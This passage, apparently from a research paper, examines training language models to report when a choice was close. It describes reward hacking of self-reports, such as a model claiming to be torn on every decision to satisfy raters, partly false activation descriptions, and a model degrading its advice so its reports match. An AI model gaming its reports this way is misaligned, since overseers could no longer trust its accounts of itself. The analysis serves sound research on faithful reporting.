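Singh and colleagues argue that self-monitoring takes more than a causal link between a model's internal state and its report. In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a limit would not count, because nothing in it represents the model's state as a state. They may be right about introspection in that strong sense. But a faithful report of closeness only has to be accurate, follow changes in the process, and stay the same when a change in wording doesn't affect the margin. A rule that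 wrote "this choice was close" whenever the margin fell below 0.5 would meet these requirements.

### Training that breaks the link

Training can improve self-reports, so developers may want to train models to make remarks like "I was torn." The result depends on what the training rewards. If raters score how thoughtful a remark sounds, a model can get a top score by saying it was torn about every decision.

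Šekrst and Geld describe the same problem in a method that translates activations into English. Training rewards a description if a second model can use it to rebuild the original activations. They imagine a description of activations as responding to words like "sorry" and reflecting a decision to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the activations, so the part about softening bad news can be false without lowering the reward. People would naturally read both parts as an explanation.

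Using human judgments of difficulty as training labels is also risky. Suppose people are divided on 60% of a set of dilemmas and the model's choices are close on 6%. Labels that mark the model as torn wherever people are divided would be correct on at most 46% of the dilemmas, which is the 6% where the model's choices are close plus the 40% where people aren't divided.

Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that this much disagreement could be a problem. They varied how often the training descriptions agreed with the model's current behavior and replaced the rest with random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the descriptions agreed. At 60% or below, the reports matched neither the old behavior nor the new. Coupling can survive more disagreement in other cases. It persisted when Qwen3-8B trained on descriptions of Llama's behavior, which agreed with its own on only 53%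 of examples, though the accuracy of its reports fell from 88% to 69%. Human difficulty labels might do more damage than random errors or Llama's descriptions, because they give the model a simple alternative to learn, which is what people find hard.

Rewarding the match between reports and behavior avoids this problem, but a model can then improve the match by changing its behavior instead of its reports. For example, it could learn to answer at random whenever it calls a dilemma hard, which would make its reports accurate but its advice worse. Pres and colleagues warn about such degenerate solutions, and suggest combining this training with rewards for helpfulness or limiting how much training can change the model.

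A more careful procedure would start by measuring the model's choice probabilities on many dilemmas. Developers would then train the model to report those probabilities, with a penalty for changing its choices, and test it on new dilemmas, including some where it and people disagree about how hard the choice is. They would also need to repeat the test after later training. Pres and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning can make stated confidence less accurate, and a later reward for tone could weaken the link between the model's reports and its choice probabilities without changing its recommendations.
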